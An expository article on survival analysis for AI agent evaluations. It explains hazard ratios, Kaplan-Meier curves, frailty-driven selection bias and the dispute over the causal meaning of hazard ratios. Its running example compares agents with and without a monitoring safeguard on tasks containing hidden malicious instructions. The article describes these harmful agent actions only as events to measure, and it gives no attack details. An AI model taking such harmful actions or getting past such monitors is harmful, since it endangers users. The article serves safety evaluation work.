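# Comparing failure rates among surviving AI agent episodes: selection bias in hazard ratios and what to report instead

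## Hazards, survival curves and the comparison of two agents

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, such as a death, a relapse or a machine breakdown. Evaluators have begun to apply it to AI agents, which are language models that work through a task over many steps, calling tools and acting on the results. A plain failure rate counts a harmful action at step 3 the same as one at step 300, while survival analysis takes the timing into account. However, the most natural way to compare two agents over time is to compare their failure rates among the episodes still surviving at each step, and this comparison is subject to selection bias, a problem long familiar in medicine.

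Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a safeguard works, such as a second model that checks each action before it runs. The evaluator has 2,000 tasks, some of which contain a trap, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. The evaluator randomly assigns half of the tasks to the agent with the safeguard and the other half to the same agent without it, then logs the step of the first harmful action in each run. An *episode* is one run of an agent on one task, from its start to completion, failure or stop. The *arms* of the experiment are the two settings, with and without the safeguard.

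### Which step is the failure, and on what clock

Logging "the step of the first harmful action" is not straightforward. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026), a study of safeguards for agents that operate phone apps, describes a money transfer to the wrong person. The agent selects the wrong recipient at step 6, presses Send at step 8, and presses Confirm at step 9, when the money moves. *MobileGrail* labels only step 9 as unsafe, and the software behind its test apps verifies that label by recording what each action changed. It treats blocking separately, and a safeguard may justifiably intervene at any point from step 6 onwards. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks three points in an unsafe run: the step where the risk first becomes visible, the step that breaks the policy, and the last step at which intervening still prevents the harm.

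The event the evaluator measures is the violation itself, defined by the same rule in both arms. A block does not count as a failure, because counting it as one would make a safeguard that blocks often look dangerous.

*DreamGuard* (2026) includes runs in its overall scores but excludes them from its timing metrics when the log doesn't make clear which step was the violation. Excluding these runs is reasonable when scoring a monitor. In a comparison of two arms, it would remove failures while keeping every success, so the arm with less clear logs would look better than it is.

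The evaluator also has to choose how to measure time. Steps are the easiest to count, but a step can contain ten tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) or ten thousand. Clock time makes a safeguard that slows every step look better than it is, because the same harmful action happens later even though the agent's behavior is unchanged. Labels for time units can also be misleading. In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026), agents take a version of the marshmallow test, in which they can accept a small reward now or wait for a larger one. The "minutes" in the results are steps, because the prompt at each step included the number of minutes that had passed.

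Another possible clock is the time a human needs for the task. Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), defining a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it. Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human task time, which would give each agent a half-life. But each task in such data has only one length. Zhao points out in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that the resulting curve therefore compares short tasks with long ones and doesn't show how the failure rate changes between the early and late parts of a single task. The evaluator's log records episodes as they unfold, so from here on the clock is the step count.

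### From hazards to a survival curve

At the start of any step, the *risk set* consists of the episodes that are still running and have not yet failed. The *hazard* at step *t*, written *h(t)*, is the probability of failing at that step among the episodes in the risk set. (In continuous time the hazard becomes a rate: the probability of failing in a very short interval, divided by the interval's length.) The *survival curve*, *S(t)*, is the share of all episodes that started which have not failed by step *t*. To get past step *t* an episode has to get past every step before it, so if failure is the only thing that can end an episode early,

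S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

With a constant hazard of 5% per step, the survival curve falls to 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, after 20 steps. The remaining 0.64 is the *cumulative incidence*, the share of all episodes that have had the harmful failure by then.

A survival curve divides by all the episodes that started, while a hazard divides by those that remain, so the ratio of two agents' cumulative risks differs from the ratio of their hazards. *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* (Dumas and Stensrud, 2025) gives the example of a treatment that halves a yearly hazard of 5%. After five years, the ratio of cumulative risks is 0.53 rather than 0.5. If the same hazards continued for twenty years, it would be 0.62.

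In real logs, some episodes end before the agent fails or finishes the task, because the evaluator's server crashes or the episode reaches the step limit. Such an episode is *censored*, meaning that observation stopped while a failure could still have occurred. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied this definition to 84,540 runs of the marshmallow task. An agent that took the early reward had failed and left the risk set, and an agent that was still waiting at step 20 was censored at that step.

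The standard tool for such data is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. It estimates each hazard as the number of failures at a step divided by the size of the risk set, then substitutes these estimates into the formula above. Suppose ten episodes from one arm have a limit of 20 steps. Five take a harmful action, at steps 2, 4, 4, 8 and 13. Two others crash, one after step 6 and one after step 10. The remaining three reach the limit.

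| Step | Episodes at risk | Harmful failures | Censored after this step | Share getting through | Survival curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 7/9 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 5/6 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 13 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.44 |

The estimate at step 20 is 0.44. Treating the two crashed episodes as successes would have given 0.50, and excluding them would have given 0.38. The Kaplan-Meier method uses each of them for as long as it ran. The area under the curve up to step 20 is the *restricted mean survival time*, which is the average time to the first harmful action, with 20 entered for an episode that never reaches one. Here it is about 12.6 steps. These estimates are imprecise because there are only ten episodes. The usual formula gives the 0.44 a standard error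 of about 0.17. The last drop in the curve rests on one failure among four episodes, and survival data are nearly always this sparse at late times.

The method also requires censoring to be unrelated to the outcome, so that the censored cases would have gone on to fail as often as the cases still under observation (D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues, 2021, *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*). A random server crash probably meets this requirement, but a crash that the agent caused by deleting system files does not.

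An episode that has ended in success cannot fail later, so completion is a *competing event*, which Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018) define in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* as an event that makes the event of interest impossible. Suppose that the episodes ending after steps 6 and 10 had finished their tasks instead of crashing. Then five of the ten episodes ever did harm, a cumulative incidence of 0.50, but one minus the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which censors those two episodes, still gives 0.56. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* warns of the same overestimate for hip replacements, where a patient who has died can no longer need a second operation. D'Arrigo and colleagues make this mistake in their worked example on cardiovascular death, where they censor a patient who died of cancer. Young and colleagues show that the higher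 figure can be interpreted as the risk if the competing event were abolished, but an evaluator rarely wants to know how much harm agents would do if they never finished anything. Other estimators correctly treat completion as a competing event.

### What a random start guarantees

Each task in the pool has two possible histories, one with the safeguard and one without, and the evaluator sees only one of them. Random assignment makes which one the evaluator sees independent of both histories. The two arms therefore start out alike on average, both in their mix of easy and hard tasks and in properties nobody has measured. Chance can still leave some imbalance, but little with a thousand tasks per arm. If 30% of all episodes without the safeguard end in harm and 20% of all episodes with it do, the 10-point difference is an unbiased estimate of the safeguard's effect on that pool of tasks.

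This guarantee covers comparisons between all the episodes that started, and comparisons within subgroups defined by something fixed at the start, such as whether the task involves payments. It does not cover subgroups defined by a *post-treatment variable*, which is anything the assigned arm can affect.

Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, illustrate the point with a school that randomly assigns pupils to a civics course meant to raise voter turnout. A researcher measures pupils' political interest after the course and compares only those with low interest. The low-interest pupils who took the course are those it failed to interest, while those who did not take it include many it would have interested. The comparison could therefore make a useful course look harmful. Trained researchers regularly miss this problem.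 Montgomery and colleagues found that 35 of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals conditioned on a post-treatment variable in some way.

Whether an episode is still running at step 10 is a post-treatment variable, because if the safeguard has any effect, it changes which episodes last that long. Whether the monitor has flagged an episode yet is another, because the safeguard changes what the agent does and therefore what there is to flag. The hazard at the first step avoids this problem because every episode is in the risk set then. Every later hazard describes only the surviving episodes, and Young and colleagues stress that the treatment may have affected which episodes survive.

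Which episodes survive matters because tasks differ in ways that the log does not show. In statistics, *frailty* is an unmeasured factor that multiplies an episode's hazard. In Zhao's model of agents, it represents the difficulty of a task, and every run of the same task shares it. For harmful actions, it could also represent how tempting a shortcut is or how well somebody has disguised a malicious instruction. The hazard of episode *i* is *Zᵢ* × *h₀(t)*, where *h₀(t)* is a baseline common to all episodes and *Zᵢ* is the episode's frailty. If the baseline is 1% per step, a task with a frailty of 8 has a hazard of 8% per step and a task with a frailty of 1 has a hazard of 1%, but the evaluator cannot tell from the log which is which.

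### One ratio, or one for each period

The usual way to compare two arms on time-to-event data is the *hazard ratio*, the hazard in one arm divided by the hazard in the other. The statistician David Cox's *proportional hazards model* reduces the whole comparison to a single such number. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *How to interpret hazard ratios*, write it as

h(t | arm) = h₀(t) × exp(β × arm),

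where *arm* is 1 with the safeguard and 0 without it. The baseline hazard *h₀(t)* can rise and fall in any way over the episode, and the model does not specify it. What the model does fix is the ratio between the arms, exp(β), which has to be the same at every moment. A ratio of 0.5 means that, at any given time, the survivors in the safeguarded arm are failing at half the rate of the survivors in the other arm. Bartlett and colleagues caution that it does not generally mean that the safeguard halves the hazard of each individual episode, because of frailty.

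Agent studies often use a closely related model that works in discrete steps and compares odds instead of rates. Manakina and colleagues used such a model and found a single odds ratio of 0.78 for the entire run, which means that at each step, the odds of taking the early reward were 0.78 times as high for agents that could not see their peers as for agents that could.

If the true hazard ratio changes over time, Cox's model still returns a single figure, a weighted average of the changing values. Bartlett and colleagues point out that the weights depend on the pattern of censoring. Raising the step limit from 20 to 50 could therefore change the reported ratio even if both agents stayed the same.

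To avoid averaging the hazard ratio over the whole episode, an evaluator can split the episode into periods and estimate a *period-specific hazard ratio* in each, using only the episodes that have not failed before that period begins. Suppose the ratio is 0.5 for steps 1 to 5, 0.7 for steps 6 to 10 and 0.9 for steps 11 to 20, with enough episodes that chance is not a serious explanation. The safeguard appears to become less effective as the episode goes on. An evaluator who believes this may recommend resetting the safeguard every ten steps or not using the agent for long tasks.

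Martinussen, Vansteelandt and Andersen, in *Subtleties in the interpretation of hazard ratios* (2018), examine what can be learned about a treatment in the extreme case where the hazard ratio reaches 1 after a certain time and stays there. An evaluator faces a milder form of this question when the ratio moves towards 1 over time and they need to judge whether the safeguard has worn off.

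## Derivation: why comparing survivors misleads after a fair start

A hazard ratio can rise above 1 even when the safeguard stays as effective as it was at the first step. This can happen with only two kinds of task.

### A safeguard that never weakens

The opening example has 2,000 tasks, 1,000 in each arm, and we divide every episode into blocks of ten steps. Half of the tasks in each arm are ordinary and half are tempting, but the log does not record which are which. Without the safeguard, the agent has a 2% chance of taking a harmful action in each block of an ordinary task and a 40% chance in each block of a tempting one. The safeguard halves these chances in every block, to 1% and 20%.

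To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume no episode finishes or crashes in the first six blocks. The counts are averages over many repetitions of the experiment, so some include fractions of a failure. An entry such as "490 + 300" means 490 ordinary and 300 tempting episodes are still at risk when the block begins.

| Block | At risk, no safeguard | Failures | Hazard | At risk, safeguard | Failures | Hazard | Hazard ratio |
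|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 + 500 | 210.0 | 21.00% | 500 + 500 | 105.0 | 10.50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 490 + 300 | 129.8 | 16.43% | 495 + 400 | 85.0 | 9.49% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 480 + 180 | 81.6 | 12.36% | 490 + 320 | 68.9 | 8.51% | 0.69 |
| 4 | 471 + 108 | 52.6 | 9.09% | 485 + 256 | 56.1 | 7.56% | 0.83 |
| 5 | 461 + 65 | 35.1 | 6.68% | 480 + 205 | 45.8 | 6.68% | 1.00 |
| 6 | 452 + 39 | 24.6 | 5.01% | 475 + 164 | 37.5 | 5.87% | 1.17 |

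Without the safeguard, 10 ordinary and 200 tempting episodes fail in block 1, leaving 490 and 300. In block 2, 2% of the 490 fail (9.8) and 40% of the 300 fail (120), for a total of 129.8 failures among 790 episodes, or 16.43%. The same calculation for the safeguarded arm gives 84.95 failures among 895 episodes, or 9.49%. The block 2 hazard ratio is therefore 9.49/16.43, or 0.58.

The safeguard is the same in block 6 as in block 1, but the two risk sets now contain different mixes of tasks. The unsafeguarded agent fails early on most of its tempting tasks, so only 39 of the original 500 remain at the start of block 6, or 7.9% of that arm's survivors. The safeguarded arm still has 164, or 25.6% of its survivors. High-hazard cases leave the risk set first, and they leave faster in the riskier arm, which epidemiologists call *depletion of susceptibles*. The safeguarded arm has the higher hazard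 in block 6 because it still contains about 125 extra tempting episodes. Those episodes survived the first five blocks only because of the safeguard.

Giving both arms the same mix of tasks restores the true ratio. If 25.6% of the unsafeguarded survivors were on tempting tasks, as in the safeguarded arm, their hazard in block 6 would be 0.744 × 2% + 0.256 × 40%, or about 11.7%. The safeguarded arm's hazard of 5.87% is half of that.

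The ratio keeps rising after block 6 and peaks at 1.43 in block 9. It drops below 1 again in block 15 and reaches 0.52 by block 30, when nearly all the tempting episodes have failed in both arms and only ordinary tasks are being compared. An evaluator with a limit of 100 steps would not see the ratio fall back below 1, and could easily report that the safeguard increases the risk of failure in long episodes. In fact, the safeguard halved the risk on every task in every block, and the share of all episodes that had failed was lower with it throughout.

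*Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* (Bartlett, Magirr and Morris, 2026) uses the same construction with a milder contrast. Its high-risk patients have five times the hazard of its low-risk patients, whereas the tempting tasks above have twenty times the hazard of the ordinary ones. The treatment again halves every patient's hazard. At time 5, 27% of the treated survivors are high-risk, compared with 12% of the untreated survivors. The hazard ratio rises to about 0.73 and then falls back to 0.5 without reaching 1.

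### Survival as a collider

*Does Cox analysis of a randomized survival study yield a causal treatment effect?* (Aalen, Cook and Røysland, 2015) explains the imbalance with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. For the safeguard experiment, the graph has four nodes: the arm, the task's frailty, survival to the start of block 6, and survival to the end of block 6. The arm has an arrow to both survival nodes, because the safeguard lowers the risk before and during block 6. Frailty also has an arrow to both. The earlier survival node has an arrow to the later one, because an episode that has failed stays failed. No arrow connects the arm with frailty, because the evaluator assigned the arms at random.

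Survival to the start of block 6 is a *collider*, meaning a node that two arrows point into. Selecting cases by the value of a collider can create an association between its causes, which here are the arm and the task. At the start of the experiment, an episode in either arm has a 50% chance of being on a tempting task. Among the survivors at block 6, the chance is 26% in one arm and 8% in the other, so knowing the arm now helps to predict the task. The task also affects the risk of failure during block 6, so the hazard ratio for that block mixes the effect of the safeguard with the difference in tasks. Comparing the shares of all 1,000 starting episodes that get past block 6 avoids this problem.

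Selecting on a collider does not always unbalance the arms, so Aalen and colleagues add a calculation. Among the survivors at time *t*, the share with arm *x* and frailty *z* is proportional to

P(x) × P(z) × exp(−H(t, x, z)),

where *H* is the hazard of such an episode added up from the start to time *t*, and exp(−*H*) is its probability of surviving that long. Arm and frailty stay independent only if the last factor splits into one part that depends on the arm and another that depends on frailty. This requires the hazard to be a sum, *a(t, x)* + *b(t, z)*. A safeguard that halves every hazard multiplies instead of adding, and so does Cox's model. Aalen and colleagues stress that a good fit is no protection, since a Cox model with the arm as its only variable can fit the data perfectly and still have this problem.

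They also imagine a trial that would avoid the bias. Whenever a patient dies before time *t*, the investigators substitute an identical patient who is still alive, so the groups at time *t* have the same composition as the groups at the start. Nobody can do this with patients, but an evaluator of agents could come close by rerunning each task until a run reaches block 6, provided that frailty depends on the task and not on the particular run. This would be slow because an unsafeguarded episode on a tempting task gets through five blocks only 8% of the time, so each such task would need about 13 attempts.

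### The general formula, and the gamma case

Suppose that the safeguard multiplies every episode's hazard, *Zᵢ* × *h₀(t)*, by the same number *r* at all times. The hazard that the evaluator observes in an arm is the average of the individual hazards over that arm's survivors. The baseline *h₀(t)* cancels when one arm's hazard is divided by the other's, which leaves

observed ratio = r × (mean frailty of safeguarded survivors) / (mean frailty of unsafeguarded survivors).

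*The built-in selection bias of hazard ratios formalized using structural causal models* (Post, van den Heuvel and Putter, 2024) proves this without assuming any particular distribution of frailty. In the worked example, the baseline failure rate is 2% per block, and frailty is 1 for ordinary tasks and 20 for tempting tasks. At the start of block 6, the survivors' mean frailty is 5.87 with the safeguard and 2.51 without it, so the observed hazard ratio is 0.5 × 5.87 / 2.51 = 1.17.

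With a helpful safeguard, frail episodes fail and drop out more slowly, so the fraction is above 1 and the observed ratio is higher than *r*. With a harmful one they drop out faster, so the fraction is below 1 and the observed ratio is lower than *r*. Either way the effect looks weaker than it is, and with enough selection it appears to reverse.

How the ratio moves over time depends on the distribution of frailty. Statisticians often choose the gamma distribution, a skewed distribution on the positive numbers, because it makes the algebra easy. With mean 1 and variance *v*, its density is proportional to

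z^(1/v − 1) × exp(−z/v).

Let *L* be the cumulative baseline hazard, which is *h₀* added up from the start to time *t*. An unsafeguarded episode with frailty *z* survives to time *t* with probability exp(−*zL*). Multiplying the density by this probability gives the distribution of frailty among the survivors, which is proportional to

z^(1/v − 1) × exp(−z(1/v + L)).

This is another gamma distribution, and its mean is 1/(1 + *vL*). The safeguard replaces *L* with *rL*, so the mean among safeguarded survivors is 1/(1 + *vrL*). Putting both means into the general formula gives

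observed ratio = r(1 + vL) / (1 + vrL).

With *r* = 0.5 and *v* = 1, the ratio starts at 0.50. It rises to 0.67 when half of the unsafeguarded episodes have failed, 0.80 when three quarters have, and 0.91 when nine tenths have. When *r* is below 1, the ratio approaches 1 but stays below it, because the numerator expands to *r* + *vrL* and the denominator is 1 + *vrL*.

In the two-group example, the hazard ratio does rise above 1. This happens when the mean frailty of the safeguarded survivors is more than 1/*r* times that of the unsafeguarded survivors, or more than twice as high when *r* is 0.5. In the gamma model, the ratio of mean frailties approaches 2 but stays below it. In the two-group example, that ratio reaches 2.34 in block 6 because the tempting tasks have nearly vanished from the unsafeguarded arm but are still common in the safeguarded arm.

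Post and colleagues work out the ratio for two other frailty distributions. With inverse Gaussian frailty, it tends to the square root of *r*, which is 0.71 for a safeguard that halves every hazard. With their version of compound Poisson frailty, under which some individuals can never fail, it crosses 1 and tends to the square root of 1/*r*, or 1.41. Agent evaluations can easily resemble this last case, because if only some tasks in a pool contain a trap, that failure cannot happen in the many others. If the ordinary tasks in the worked example had a hazard of zero, the ratio would already be 1.71 in block 6 and would keep rising without limit. In medicine, a 2010 commentary by the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán made this apparent reversal widely known. Hernán argued that a treatment that is harmful throughout could look protective late in the follow-up, as Abrahamowicz, Beauchamp and colleagues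 (2025) recount in *Revisiting the hazards of hazard ratios through simulations and case studies*.

### Acting on the ratio

An evaluator who sees a ratio of 1.00 in block 5 might switch the safeguard off from block 6 to save money. The hazard in that arm would be 11.7% in block 6 instead of 5.87%, and the ratio would rise to 2.34. Aalen and colleagues give a gamma version of this experiment with *r* = 0.5 and *v* = 2. When the treated group goes back to the control treatment at time 2, the hazard ratio rises from 0.83 to 1.67, which an evaluator could not have predicted from the earlier ratios.

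We cannot tell from the log whether the safeguard has faded, because a second explanation fits the table equally well. In this explanation, all the tasks are alike, the unsafeguarded agent's hazard really falls from 21% to 5% over an episode, and the safeguard really deteriorates until it raises the hazard by 17% in block 6. The expected number of failures in each cell is the same under both explanations, so more episodes would not help distinguish them as long as each task appears only once.

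Running each task several times helps distinguish a fading effect from frailty. *Nonproportional hazards and unobserved heterogeneity in clustered survival data* (Balan and Putter, 2019) studies data in which several observations share one frailty, as repeated runs of a task would. In simulations with a fading effect but no frailty, the test often falsely detected frailty when clusters were small, and did so less often as clusters grew towards ten observations. Under a shared-frailty model, the hazard ratio between two members of the same cluster stays constant over time, so an evaluator who runs every task repeatedly in both arms can look for fading within tasks.

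### When the bias disappears

The bias arises only after the safeguard has affected survival. If it has not affected any episode so far, both arms have lost the same kinds of episode and their survivors are still comparable. A safeguard that never has any effect therefore gives a ratio of 1 in every block, apart from chance. For this reason, Aalen and colleagues accept the Cox model, with suitable standard errors, for testing whether a treatment has any effect, but object to its estimate of the effect's size. If a safeguard starts working only in block 4, the ratio of 0.50 in that block is correct, and the drift begins in block 5.

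The bias also arises only when tasks differ in hazard. If every task had a hazard of 21% per block, the ratio would be 0.50 throughout. But a steady ratio in real data does not prove that the tasks are alike, because a real change in the safeguard's effect can cancel out the selection, though Dumas and Stensrud call this sort of cancellation miraculous.

Finally, the bias arises only because episodes fail and leave the risk sets. Dividing the hazards in the worked example by 100 gives 0.0002 and 0.004 per block. With everything else unchanged, tempting tasks are still twenty times as dangerous as ordinary ones, but only about 12 in 1,000 unsafeguarded episodes fail in six blocks. The two risk sets therefore barely change, and the ratio in block 6 is still 0.50.

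However, failures have to be rare on the dangerous tasks too, and a low overall rate does not guarantee this. Suppose 99% of tasks in a large deployment have a hazard of 0.0002 per block and the other 1% have a hazard of 0.40. About 11 in 1,000 unsafeguarded episodes would fail in six blocks, slightly fewer than before. Yet with a safeguard that halves every hazard, the hazard ratio in block 6 would be 1.48, because most failures come from the dangerous 1% and the unsafeguarded arm loses those tasks much faster.

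All of this assumes that only failure removes episodes from the risk set. In real logs, episodes also leave when they finish. Finishing is a competing event, and Aalen and colleagues point out that competing events cause additional selection. For example, a safeguard that slows ordinary tasks more than tempting ones changes which episodes are still running at block 6, even if it prevents no harm.

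Studies that report odds ratios have a further problem, which starts in the first period. *A DAG-based comparison of interventional effect underestimation between composite endpoint and multi-state analysis in cardiovascular trials* gives an example with equal numbers of low-risk and high-risk patients, whose risks without treatment are 1/3 and 2/3. Treatment halves the odds in each group, which lowers the risks to 1/5 and 1/2. The overall risk falls from 50% to 35%, so the odds ratio for the whole trial is 0.54 rather than 0.50, before anyone has left the risk set. This gap arises because odds do not average across groups the way probabilities do, and is not selection bias. At the second time point, when selection has begun, the odds ratio is 0.58.

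### Effects that differ between tasks, and hazard differences

Real safeguards probably help some tasks more than others. Suppose that every task has a hazard of 20% per block without the safeguard. The safeguard detects the trap in half of the tasks, where it cuts the hazard to 2%, and does nothing for the rest. The average ratio across the whole pool is 0.55 in every block. The observed ratio falls from 0.55 in block 1 to 0.34 in block 6, so this time the safeguard appears to improve even though its effect on each task stays the same. The ratio falls because the tasks on which the safeguard works make up a growing share of the safeguarded survivors.

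When tasks differ both in their hazard and in how much the safeguard helps them, the two kinds of selection can bias the observed hazard ratio in opposite directions. Post and colleagues simulate a treatment that cuts the hazard tenfold for 90% of people, raises it sixfold for 3% and leaves it unchanged for the rest. The observed ratio first falls below the true average of one third, then rises above it. For a treatment that is harmful on average, both kinds of selection usually lower the observed ratio. Post and colleagues also show that an observed ratio below 1 can come from a treatment whose true ratio is always above 1, and vice versa. An evaluator who doesn't know how frailty and effects are distributed therefore cannot treat the observed ratio as a cautious estimate.

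Subtracting the hazards instead of dividing them may avoid this problem. *Cox regression can be collapsible and Aalen regression can be non-collapsible* (Samuelsen, 2022) shows that if the arm and the frailty each add their own amount to the hazard, they remain independent in every risk set, as long as censoring does not link them. If a safeguard lowered every task's hazard by the same amount, the difference in hazard between the arms would then be the same in every period.

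In the worked example, halving the hazard lowers it by 1 percentage point on an ordinary task and 20 points on a tempting one. The average effect over the whole pool is −10.5 points in every block, but the observed difference among surviving episodes is −10.5 points in block 1, zero in block 5 and +0.9 points in block 6.

*Bias of the additive hazard model in the presence of causal effect heterogeneity* (Post, van den Heuvel and Putter, 2024) splits the observed difference into two parts. The first is the average effect among the treated survivors, which is −5.87 points in block 6. The second is the hazard those survivors would have had without treatment (11.74%) minus the hazard of the untreated survivors (5.01%), or 6.73 points. Together they give the misleading +0.86. If the size of the effect is unrelated to frailty, the second part is zero, but the first still changes as the people the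 treatment helps least drop out. In one of the paper's examples, treatment adds 1 to the hazard of half the population and subtracts 0.1 from the hazard of the other half. The observed difference falls from +0.45 to −0.1, so the treatment seems to turn from harmful to beneficial although its effect on each person never changes.

An earlier version of that paper, Post, van den Heuvel and Putter (2022), applies the argument to a trial that added chemotherapy to radiotherapy for throat cancer. The chemotherapy seemed to cause harm that wore off. Effects that stayed constant over time would produce much the same curve if chemotherapy raised the hazard by 0.4 for half of the patients and lowered it by 0.1 for the rest. When Post and colleagues analysed two tumour sites separately, the effects seemed to go in opposite directions, but the estimates were too uncertain to confirm this. Tumour site,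 like task type, is fixed at the start, so the randomisation still holds within each site. If the log in the worked example had recorded which tasks were tempting, the hazard ratio within each task type would have been 0.50 in all six blocks.

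## The dispute over whether a hazard ratio measures a causal effect

Among episodes that reach block 6 of the worked example, the safeguarded agent fails at 1.17 times the rate of the unsafeguarded one. Both sides accept the arithmetic, but critics say that 1.17 is not a causal effect of the safeguard, even though the evaluator assigned the safeguard at random, and defenders say that it is. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a causal effect. Evaluators mainly need to know whether a ratio that changes during the episode shows that the safeguard itself is changing.

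### The critics' case

In a 2010 commentary, Hernán objected to the single hazard ratio because it averages over the whole follow-up, and to period-specific ratios because of their "built-in selection bias."

In *Subtleties in the interpretation of hazard ratios*, Martinussen, Vansteelandt and Andersen simulated 20,000 patients, 20% at low risk and 80% at high risk. They chose the individual effects so that the treatment would appear to halve the hazard until time 4 and do nothing afterwards. The estimated ratios were 0.51 before time 4 and 1.03 after it. Yet among patients with the same frailty, the ratio stayed between 0.33 and 0.80 through time 8, so the treatment was still lowering every patient's hazard after time 4.

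Martinussen and colleagues do accept one causal reading. If the hazard ratio is the same at all times, it equals

log S₁(t) / log S₀(t),

where *S₁* and *S₀* are the survival curves with and without treatment. Both curves cover everyone who started, so this is a fair comparison. For example, if 36% of episodes survive to step 20 without a safeguard and 60% survive with it, the ratio of the logarithms is 0.5. Few people can make much sense of a ratio of log probabilities, though, and Martinussen and colleagues recommend showing the curves instead.

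Dumas and Stensrud illustrate a related problem with a hypothetical trial of endocrine therapy for breast cancer. The yearly hazard is 2.5% for patients without other illnesses and 7.5% for patients with them. The therapy halves both, so the hazard ratio is 0.5 in each subgroup in every year. But if the two subgroups start with equal numbers, the hazard ratio in the combined population rises from 0.5 in the first year to 0.503 in the second and 0.514 in the fifth.

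A measure is *collapsible* if its value for a whole population is always some weighted average of its values in the subgroups. The hazard ratio is not collapsible, since here it is 0.5 in both subgroups but 0.514 in the combined population. The difference in survival is collapsible. At five years the therapy raises survival by 5.8 percentage points in patients without other illnesses and by 14.9 points in patients with them, and the combined figure is 10.3, halfway between the two. The combined hazard ratio is only slightly different from 0.5 because few patients have died and the subgroups are not very different. The discrepancy is much larger in the safeguard example, where the ratio is 0.50 for both kinds of task but 1.17 when they are pooled.

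Critics do not fully agree on how non-collapsibility relates to selection. Martinussen and colleagues describe non-collapsibility as a difficulty in interpreting the hazard ratio, which doesn't by itself stop the ratio from being causal. In the endocrine example, however, non-collapsibility and selection have the same source. The first-year hazard ratio is a ratio of risks, which is collapsible, and the discrepancy appears only once the survivors in the two arms differ. Dumas and Stensrud trace all their complaints to this unequal depletion. They also concede that an estimate can be called biased only relative to a specified quantity, which helps explain the dispute. For the critics, that quantity is a comparison of outcomes within the same group of individuals.

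### Which definition of a causal effect

That requirement comes from the statistician Donald Rubin, who wrote with Constantine Frangakis in 2002 that a causal effect compares potential outcomes on a common set of units. A *potential outcome* is what would happen to a unit under a given assignment, such as the step at which a task would fail with the safeguard on.

James Robins and Hernán use a broader definition in their textbook, where a causal effect can be a contrast of any *functional* of the outcome distributions under different treatments. A functional is a rule that turns a distribution into a number, such as taking its median. The distributions are *marginal*, meaning that each describes outcomes under a single treatment and contains no information about how any one unit would do under both. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, defines the causal effect as a function that gives the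 distribution of outcomes for each value the treatment could be set to.

A hazard is a functional of this kind. Without the safeguard, an average of 490.8 of the 1,000 episodes get through five blocks and 466.2 get through six, so the hazard in block 6 is 1 − 466.2/490.8, or 5.01%. With the safeguard, 639.3 get through five and 601.8 get through six, so the hazard is 5.87%. Random assignment makes both survival curves unbiased, and therefore both hazards. If the evaluator put the safeguard on the whole pool, the hazard among survivors in block 6 would be 1.17 times the hazard with the safeguard off. This ratio is a causal effect under Robins' and Pearl's definitions.

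A hazard ratio is not a causal effect under Rubin's definition, because the tasks that last five blocks with the safeguard are not the same set as the tasks that last five blocks without it. However, Hernán and Robins' textbook includes hazards among its examples of what one may contrast, which is awkward for the critics. Magirr (2024), in *Causal interpretation of the hazard ratio in RCTs*, and other defenders cite the passage.

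### The defence

Prentice and Aragaki (2022), statisticians who spent years analysing the large American trials of the Women's Health Initiative, defend the hazard ratio in *Intention-to-Treat Comparisons in Randomized Trials*. They concede that comparing hazards after the start usually does not compare randomised groups, but argue that the hazards are still consequences of the assignment because nothing else differed systematically between the arms. They also argue on practical grounds that the average failure-free time barely differs between arms when failures are rare. In one of the hormone trials, a test based on hazards gave stronger evidence of extra breast cancers (p = 0.05) than a test based on restricted mean survival time (p = 0.17).

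However, Prentice and Aragaki include the evaluator's question, what the hazard ratio would be without differential selection, among the "what if" questions that trials leave open. They write that answering it requires measuring and modelling what happened after randomisation, which makes the analysis observational.

*Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* (2025) adds that when some patients are censored, meaning that observation of them stops early, analysts can still estimate the hazard from those who remain at risk. This is a good reason to estimate hazards but a weaker reason to divide one arm's late hazard by the other's, because the same hazards also give the Kaplan-Meier curves, which are safe to compare.

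Ying and Xu (2023), in *On Defense of the Hazard Ratio*, go further and say there is no selection bias. They rely on the functional argument, and they object that the selection comes from frailty rather than from using period-specific ratios. But selection bias requires both frailty and a comparison restricted to survivors.

Ying and Xu's best example is organ transplantation, where surgery raises the risk of death at first and lowers it later. They imagine a rival explanation in which the operation kills vulnerable patients early and never helps anyone. The hazard ratio starts high and ends low under both explanations, so they recommend looking at the survival curves. They are right that the curves cannot cross if the operation never helps, so a crossing would refute the rival explanation. But curves that don't cross do little to show which explanation is correct. In the safeguard example,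 real fading and pure selection predict the same counts and therefore the same curves.

Ying and Xu also describe the late benefit by comparing a transplant recipient with "the same patient without a transplant". This is a claim about one patient under two treatments, but the functional argument supports only claims about the two distributions.

### The graph argument, step by step

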